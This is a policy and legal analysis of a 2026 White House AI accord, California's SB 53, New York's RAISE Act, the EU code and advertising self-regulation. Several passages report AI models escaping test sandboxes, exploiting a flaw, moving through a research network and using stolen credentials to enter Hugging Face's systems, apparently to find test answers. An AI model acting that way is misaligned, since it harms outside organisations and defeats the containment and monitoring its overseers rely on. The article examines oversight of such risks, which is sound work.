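Companies that write their own safety frameworks also mostly decide whether they have followed them. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies promised to let an outside auditor check part of that work. Their leaders and President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the administration calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after its new official term for AI. Trump posted the text online, but the White House has kept secret its framework for testing models before release.

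### The four commitments

The accord fills one page, followed by a page of signatures. It starts from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The rest is mostly a list of four layers of controls, whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways".
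2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

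Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense, but committed to them regardless.

The clause on hacking followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments.

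### Who signed, and who could enforce it

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House's later statement lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Both had signed the 2023 White House commitments, as had nine other companies that did not sign the accord.

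Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the accord's text. According to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before. One of the people subject to the accord therefore had a large part in choosing its terms.

The accord names no penalty and no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding". "It's almost like a constitution, in a way," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, adding that he had signed it "as president". His signature does not make the companies' promises reviewable under the APA.

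When asked about misuse of AI, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would respond. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the FTC, the federal agency best placed to act if a company falsely claims to have kept the accord.

### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The White House published a timetable that evening:

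| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for putting technical controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

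The companies only agreed to aim for the final date in the timetable, so they can miss it without breaking a promise. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The timetable also gives no date for starting an audit, fixing any problems found or repeating the audit.

Each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to test. A board committee that meets in January will probably have no audit report to read, so it can check that the company has adopted the required measures but not that they work. An auditor hired before the standards are written could help write them, but it would then be judging its own work.

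The White House also described the auditor's job differently in December. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended". The statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could assess controls by checking that a company followed its procedures, but monitoring model safety requires a judgement about the model itself. Each company's contract with its auditor will determine which job the auditor does.

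### How an audit makes a company answer

An audit lets people who cannot inspect a company rely on someone who has. Suppose an auditor comes to examine a developer's filter that is meant to stop models under test from reaching the internet.

Under the accord, a company will "partner with" an auditor, so the company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. The accord leaves open whether managers or directors do the hiring. If the managers who run the filter can also decline to renew the auditor's contract, the auditor has a reason to be lenient with them.

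The auditor then needs a standard for judging the filter. "Operating as intended" refers to the company's own intentions. If the developer designed the filter to block only the routes it knew about, and a model escaped by a different one, the auditor could truthfully report that the filter had worked as intended. The minimum standards due in January may be more demanding, but the companies will set those too.

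To test the filter properly, the auditor would also need access to its logs, time with the engineers and permission to try to defeat it. The accord guarantees none of this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

The accord does specify that the findings go to the board committee, so directors can learn that the filter failed without depending on the executives responsible for it. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Reporting directly to the board is meant to address that kind of failure.

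Nothing requires the company to publish the findings or send them to the government. Democratic congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

After a bad finding, the committee is supposed to make sure the company repairs the filter. If the company does not, the accord provides for nothing further. It does not require a pause in testing or a delay to the model's release, and the auditor has no stated right to make the finding public.

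In Bovens's terms, the board committee is a forum to which managers answer, and the board can dismiss those managers. The accord therefore makes managers more accountable to directors but does much less to make the company accountable to outsiders.

### The comparison with financial audit

US law answers the same questions in much more detail for the accounts of companies listed on a stock exchange.

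| Question | The accord | Financial audit of a US listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays? | Partly settled: the company chooses, but the accord does not specify who decides within it | The company pays, but a committee of independent directors hires and oversees the auditor |
| What standard applies? | Open: the company's own intentions, plus minimum standards still to come | Accounting and auditing standards that outside bodies write and publish |
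| What access does the auditor get? | Open | Enough to support its opinion; misleading an auditor is illegal |
| Who receives the report? | Settled: the board committee | The board, shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| What does the public see? | Open | The auditor's opinion, every year |
| What follows a bad finding? | Partly settled: the committee ensures a repair | The company must disclose any serious weakness in its financial controls, and the SEC can take action |

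Many of these rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. In 2000, Enron paid its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The Act barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, including designing financial systems they would later examine. It also created a board to inspect and discipline the auditors.

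Companies still pay their financial auditors, so an audit can be sound even when the company being audited pays for it. The law has other people oversee the auditor and makes it harder for managers to dismiss one they dislike. A listed company that changes auditors must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old firm, which can publicly dispute the company's account. AI developers could adopt that rule without waiting for Congress.

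If a financial auditor reports to a company's directors that managers have failed to deal with an illegal act that seriously affects the accounts, the directors have one business day to inform the SEC. If they do not, the auditor must do it. The accord has no equivalent rule, and creating one would probably take legislation, since a government agency would have to receive the report.

Financial auditors have an advantage over AI auditors in one respect. Accountants have had decades to agree on how to measure a company's revenue, while AI researchers have no agreed measure of whether a model is aligned. An AI auditor can already establish that a filter was switched on and that someone read its alerts, but would find it harder to establish that the filter was good enough.

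### What the auditing firms want

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that audits companies' technology and sells accredited AI assurance. Desai objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

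Schellman, which would profit from stricter rules, complains that the accord lacks definitions. Anyone can confirm this by reading the accord, which is one page long.

Desai's remedies deserve more caution. They include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, outside review of auditors' work and, "where appropriate", accreditation. Disclosure would take little effort and help almost everyone, but accreditation would favour firms like Schellman that already have it over small research groups that may know more about how models fail. Desai acknowledges part of this difficulty, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

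The accountants' professional body, AICPA, and a certification company, AIUC, have announced a package, already on sale, that combines SOC 2, a common examination of a company's data controls, with AIUC's quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai calls it a promising step. The package shows that auditors can test AI systems regularly, but a test designed for businesses buying AI agents may not cover biological weapons or a model that escapes during training. Some lawmakers would go further and have the government license the verifiers.

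### What a board committee adds

Stock exchanges bar members of a listed company's audit committee from taking consulting fees from the company. The accord does not appear to set a similar rule for its safety committees. Even a formally independent committee can have little power over managers. Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him, whatever an auditor tells them.

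OpenAI already had such a committee. In September 2024 it announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee with the power to delay a release. The executives' reported response to the later warnings suggests that such a committee does not ensure that managers act on what their staff tell them.

Corporate law can give a committee's work some force. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the company's directors, partly because the board had no committee or regular procedure for overseeing food safety (*Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019).

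An AI developer's directors could face a similar suit if they ignored an auditor's report that the internet filter had failed. They could not protect themselves by avoiding bad news, because Blue Bell's directors were sued for having no system to report such news to the board. But these suits are hard to win, since the shareholder must show bad faith and not just poor judgement. The people whose systems the model broke into could not sue in this way unless they also owned shares.

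### The case for starting with a voluntary accord

According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and the vice president praised this approach on the day of the signing. Trump told reporters that frontier models are "very complex" and very hard for an outsider to "get into". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and has argued that existing security laws will punish those that neglect problems.

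Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. A class action against OpenAI supports both sides. It accuses the company of violating a California computer-crime statute when its models broke into Hugging Face. The plaintiffs are using existing law, but they could not use it until the break-in had happened.

The signers presented the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg said it "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and argued that several layers of auditing would build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei, who has called for slower AI development, told reporters it was only "a start".

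Speed is the best argument for the voluntary approach. Congress was at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force. The accord seems to have gone from idea to signature in about a week, and the companies are due to have auditors three months after signing. Voluntary audits could also help people learn what an AI audit should examine before a legislature writes it into law. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open.

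Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, disagrees with the whole approach. He told NPR, in comments quoted by Duball, that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the meeting showed that the government was listening to concerns without giving up its view that regulation inhibits innovation.

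The accord improves on the 2023 commitments, which assigned nobody to check whether companies kept them. But Trump's point about complexity is hard to reconcile with the accord's third commitment, because an auditor is also an outsider who has to examine the models. The public can learn from voluntary audits only if somebody publishes the results. If every report stays with a board committee, Congress will know little more about AI auditing in a year than it does now.

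### What an outsider can check

After December 31, 2026:

- Has each company announced a roadmap? This is the easiest commitment to check, because the companies agreed to make an announcement. A useful roadmap would list particular controls and give a date for each.
- Has the company named its auditor? It did not promise to. With a name, outsiders can look for other business between the two and ask whether the auditor helped design the controls.
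- Who hired the auditor, and what may it examine? A company could publish the scope of the work without revealing anything sensitive.
- Who leads the internal team, and to whom does that person report? Outsiders will mostly have to take the company's word that the team exists and has enough staff.

After January 31, 2027:

- Are the minimum standards public? The companies agreed to have them, not to publish them. If several companies do publish, readers can compare them and see whose are weakest.
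- Has the board committee met, and who sits on it? Listed companies name the members of their main board committees in yearly filings, but the minutes of a meeting normally stay private.

With no deadline:

- Has any auditor finished? A company could publish a summary that names the auditor, the standard it used and the parts it did not examine.
- Did the auditor find problems, and has the company fixed them? Outsiders can confirm this only if the company or the auditor discloses it, or if a later incident reveals that a control the auditor had examined did not work.

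## California's law holding developers to their published frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, sets a penalty for a large AI developer that ignores its own safety framework, whereas the White House accord names no penalty for a company that ignores it. The developer still writes the framework, but it must publish and follow it, explain any material change, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about it.

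The law was a compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and signed this one only after legislators softened it to overcome industry objections, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists the advocacy group Encode Justice among the bill's sponsors and Anthropic among its supporters. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lobbied against the law but said in August 2026 that it should go further. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules could also obstruct OpenAI's competitors.

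### Thresholds, duties and penalties

The Act covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

The frameworks must address catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

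| Duty | Who must comply | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Large developers | Attorney General |
| Review it yearly, and publish any material change with reasons within 30 days | Large developers | Attorney General |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments | Attorney General, against large developers |
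| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; for large ones this includes statements about following the framework | Attorney General, against large developers |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company | Large developers | Attorney General |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | All frontier developers | Attorney General, against large developers |
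| Do not silence or punish protected whistleblowers | All frontier developers | The employee, in court |

The penalty for each violation depends on how serious it is and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the Act but faces no penalty under it.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and risks from using models internally. The Act does not set how safe a model must be or where the thresholds should lie. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions as far as it can and keeps the full text for five years.

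A member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but the Act does not entitle that person to a reply. The Act also does not let anyone object to a framework before it takes effect, because a developer has up to 30 days after a change to publish the new text and the reasons for the change.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first public allegation under the Act came within weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that tracks companies' Seoul commitments, said the release breached OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and sets safeguards for each.

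OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, a safety report, described the model as the company's first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level, but it activated what it called the associated safeguards anyway.

The dispute is over which safeguards OpenAI's framework required. When cybersecurity risk is high, the framework calls for special measures to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that The Midas Project read this as applying to any model at the High level and said OpenAI did not appear to have put the measures in place.

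OpenAI replied that this reading was wrong and that it was complying with the law. It said the extra measures are necessary only when a model has both high cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. But the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card.

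That concession matters legally because the framework is the only standard the Attorney General could enforce. If the case had gone to court, a judge would have had to decide whose favor to resolve the ambiguity in. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly. A framework resembles both, since the company drafts it and a statute penalizes violations, and no court appears to have ruled on how to read one.

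The judge might also have asked whether OpenAI had clarified the framework or changed it. If the autonomy condition was new and material, the Act required OpenAI to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. A sentence in a system card was enough if the framework had always included the condition.

The Act excuses a misleading statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no similar excuse for failing to follow the framework, so OpenAI's good faith would be only a partial defense.

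The allegation is plausible but unproven. The Act left OpenAI free to rewrite the ambiguous passage before the release, which would have avoided most of the argument. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have taken any public action over the model since.

The same framework came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, told Fortune (2026) that one of the models appeared to meet the framework's highest cybersecurity level, "Critical", which requires safeguards before development can continue. The Midas Project's founder agreed, pointing to how long the model had operated on its own. Both were outsiders interpreting a framework that OpenAI had written and would be the first to apply, and Encode had helped to sponsor the Act. The July models were newer and more capable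 than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour does not settle whether that model had long-range autonomy.

### Why the break-in may not have been reportable

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected their test environment to the outside, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet. They used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

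KQED reported that the Act did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state. The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

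Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and the damage was far from catastrophic, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. KQED reported that the Act expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests meant to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. The state could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply, though it would still have to show that exploiting a software flaw was a "deceptive technique" and that the episode revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI had a reasonable basis for not reporting the incident, but the Act's text leaves room for dispute.

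Even a filed report would not have been public, because the Act exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Outsiders will see only anonymised, combined information in an annual state report, which the law firm ZwillGen says is due from January 2027. Wiener told KQED that the law was still strong but the work was not finished.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

The main lawsuits over the incident rely on other laws. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST's central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

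LASST bases that claim on the state's computer-crime statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The statute forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission or causing someone else to do so. OpenAI might argue that its agents did the hacking and that the company didn't know about it. LASST counters the first argument with a different California law, also in effect since January 1, which bars a developer from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is likely to be the harder part of the case. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

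SB 53 is of little use to a plaintiff like LASST, because only the Attorney General can collect its penalties. Private plaintiffs may be able to enforce it indirectly through California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful" business practices. Courts have let plaintiffs base claims under that law on violations of statutes that give them no right to sue. A private plaintiff would have to show that it lost money or property because of the violation, so the most likely plaintiffs are companies whose systems the agents entered.

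Attorney General Rob Bonta does not have to show a loss. He subpoenaed OpenAI on the day LASST sued, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control but did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

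Those allegations resemble failing to follow a framework and misleading people about it, both of which SB 53 forbids. But the complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law instead. The state could still use SB 53 to argue that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, but it does not appear to have sought a penalty under the Act against OpenAI or anyone else.

The older laws have practical advantages. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation, but these can add up across many violations. Like nuisance law, it also lets a judge order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties. The state is asking for such an order against OpenAI, according to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A $1 million fine would matter little to a company of OpenAI's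 size, while an order about how it tests models could affect every new one.

Bonta may also be able to enforce a more specific promise. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments when Bonta cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. One commitment was an internal committee to review each model's safety.

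*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The fact that other labs have the same problem is some reason to write rules for the whole industry, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

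### How insiders' information reaches an enforcer

The Attorney General usually needs internal company evidence to prove that a developer departed from its framework. A subpoena may not produce much of it. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. An employee could tell investigators which documents to ask for.

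SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from disclosing information, or punish them for it, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies to disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem.

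Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, with monthly updates on the company's response. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for an injunction and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

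In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI gave no details.

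The researchers disputed this. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, the evaluation group OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. The letter, addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups, also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

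Neither side's public account, as Chan reports it, mentions SB 53, and nothing public indicates that the researchers have made a claim under it. The reported facts also fit the Act poorly. METR is a private nonprofit and not one of the recipients the Act lists, so an employee who shares information with it depends on the company's permission. The letter came after the dismissals, so it could not have caused them. The researchers would have a better claim if they had earlier raised a qualifying concern with a manager or the Attorney General and could show a connection between that and their dismissal. Other employment laws might also protect them.

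Employees may also have used the Act without the public knowing, because it exempts their reports from the public records law. The Attorney General's first annual report on these disclosures is due from January 2027 and will be anonymised.

The list of recipients is reasonable in principle, since a company needs some control over who receives its security details. But much of what outsiders know about AI developers' safety practices comes from evaluators such as METR, who rely on the company's staff to explain what they are looking at. An employee unsure how much to share with an evaluator will probably share less, whether or not OpenAI's account of these dismissals is right.

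### The incentive to write a vaguer framework

SB 53 holds developers to what their frameworks say, so a developer that makes a specific commitment risks a penalty it could have avoided with a vaguer one. Suppose one company's framework says it will stop training if a model reaches a certain score on a hacking test, and another's says it will take "appropriate measures". If both companies' models reach that score and both keep training, the first company has violated the law and the second probably has not.

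The Act limits this a little. A framework must cover all ten required subjects, and each transparency report must describe what the developer did under the framework. A developer that loosens its framework must also publish its reasons. These rules don't prevent vague wording, because a developer can describe its "approach" to danger thresholds without specifying any.

There is little evidence that developers have responded this way. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Anthropic's revision came nearly two months after the Act took effect, but the company blamed competition and the political climate. Stelling and colleagues had already found hedged wording throughout companies' frameworks in 2025, so the law cannot have caused all of it. Comparing the frameworks that companies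 published for the Act with their earlier ones would be a fairer test, but nobody appears to have done this.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is more suggestive. In the report announcing the model, OpenAI said that an ambiguous safeguard should be read narrowly. Under the broader reading, the safeguard would have applied to the model. If OpenAI is right, the framework had always meant the narrower reading. Either way, the drafters of the next version have good reason to state the narrower condition explicitly.

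Companies can also keep ambitious promises out of the framework they can be penalized for breaking. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so breaking its voluntary policy would not automatically count as failing to follow the framework required by law. However, the Act's ban on misleading statements still applies to the voluntary policy, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

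The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation may give a large developer little financial reason to make its framework vaguer, though the developer may worry more about the discovery process, bad publicity and evidence for other lawsuits. Raising the penalty without also setting minimum content would make vague wording more attractive.

### New York's law and the European code

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's approach by requiring large developers to write, publish and comply with their own frameworks. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and creates an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have much the same reason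 to word their frameworks cautiously as they do in California, but they risk larger penalties for repeat violations.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, describes how to meet these requirements. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that declines must show another way that it complies with the Act.

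Signatories to the code's safety chapter also write a framework, but they must send it to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the underlying duties. A vague framework is riskier in Europe than in California because it may not persuade the regulator that the company has met those duties. The public may see less than in California, since signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

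OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed a parallel scheme, such as the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final Act is narrower. It lets the state accept equivalent federal rules in place of its own incident-reporting rules, but a developer that has signed the European code must still publish a framework in California and follow it.

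## Complaint bodies and proposals for stronger soft law

Under California's Act, an outsider who thinks a developer has ignored its own framework can alert the Attorney General but has no right to an answer. Petitioning a federal agency does not help either, because a company's framework is not agency guidance. In other fields, outsiders can take such complaints to the National Advertising Division in the United States or to the national contact points that governments run under an international code for business, although neither can order a company to do anything.

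### The National Advertising Division

The US advertising industry founded the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation. NAD decides whether national advertising is truthful and accurate. BBB National Programs, the nonprofit that runs NAD, says participation is voluntary.

Almost anyone may complain under the current rules, set out in BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025). Competitors pay a fee of $8,000 to $48,000 for a standard case, depending mainly on their revenue. The advertiser has 15 business days to send evidence for its claims. Each side may then file one more reply, and NAD may meet with them. If everyone uses all the time allowed, a decision takes about 14 weeks.

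An advertiser that loses has five business days to say whether it will comply or appeal. Appeals go to the National Advertising Review Board, which normally appoints a panel of five, with three members from advertisers, one from an advertising agency and one from the public. The panel takes no new evidence but does not defer to NAD's findings. Complainants need permission from the board's chair to appeal, but advertisers do not.

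A dispute over spray paint went through every stage. Sherwin-Williams complained to NAD about claims by its competitor Rust-Oleum. On appeal, the panel recommended that Rust-Oleum stop using "2X" in the name of one of its paints. The company kept the name, so the board referred the matter to the FTC in June 2017, according to BBB National Programs' *NARB Refers Rust-Oleum to FTC After Company Fails to Comply* (2017).

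NAD cannot punish advertisers, but it can refer them to the FTC, which can open a case under Section 5 because false advertising is already illegal. In conference papers, the advertisers' trade association, ANA (2019), credits the threat of referral with persuading most advertisers to take part and comply. But the FTC does not have to act. According to an account reported by LexBlog, one official in the FTC's advertising division handled most of the referrals herself. BBB National Programs' *FTC Stats On NAD Referrals* (2019) adds that the FTC may close a case because of private information that NAD never saw, so taking no action does not mean the FTC disagreed with NAD.

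### How well advertisers comply

NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 86 of them, NAD concluded that the advertiser should change or drop at least some of its claims. NAD found the claims fully supported in six cases and referred 12, or about 8%, to the government. The rest were administrative closures and follow-up cases that ended without a referral. The National Law Review describes compliance as generally quite high.

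These figures probably overstate compliance, because NAD closes a case once the advertiser promises to comply. In 2025 Procter & Gamble challenged claims about Rascals diapers. Rascals said it disagreed with NAD's decision but would follow it, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Rascals Discontinue Diaper Absorbency and Certain Other Claims*.

In August, Procter & Gamble told NAD that some of the claims were still running. Rascals then refused to change its claim of "up to 12 hours of protection", and NAD referred the matter to the FTC and to the platforms that carried the ads. NAD might not have learned of the problem without a competitor watching.

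Competitors also brought most of the cases, 106 of the 143. NAD opened 34 through its own monitoring, and public interest groups brought three. None came from consumers, although they can also complain. The system works largely because a company that loses sales to a false claim will pay to have it stopped. An AI developer whose rival weakens a safety promise may prefer to weaken its own rather than file a complaint.

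### NAD's cases about AI

NAD opened its first inquiries involving AI in 2024, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025). It has since examined Microsoft's claims for its Copilot assistant and Apple's for Apple Intelligence. In one 2025 AI case, NAD recommended changing a productivity claim because the study behind it had measured only whether people felt more productive. NAD also examined a video in which Google's Gemini model appeared to respond faster and more smoothly than it did. Google removed the video from public listings, Advertising Week reports. By June 2026, NAD had begun its fourth AI inquiry in 12 months, into a fall-detection system (Mon, *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims*, 2026).

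These cases were all about what a product could do. A complaint about a safety framework would face two obstacles under NAD's rules. Advertising has to be a paid commercial message. NAD counts sales claims on a company's website, but a policy on catastrophic risk may not qualify. NAD can also decline a complaint that is too technical for it to analyse. A sentence on a product page such as "we test every model for dangerous capabilities before release" would be a better target than the framework itself.

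### When a participant stops trusting the process

NAD's rules forbid companies from using its decisions in their advertising. In late October 2025, AT&T ran a commercial in which the actor Luke Wilson called T-Mobile "the master of breaking promises", and NAD demanded that AT&T withdraw it. AT&T sued, arguing that NAD's procedures were largely unenforceable against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Sues Advertising Watchdog, Says Recent Campaign Did Not Violate Rules*.

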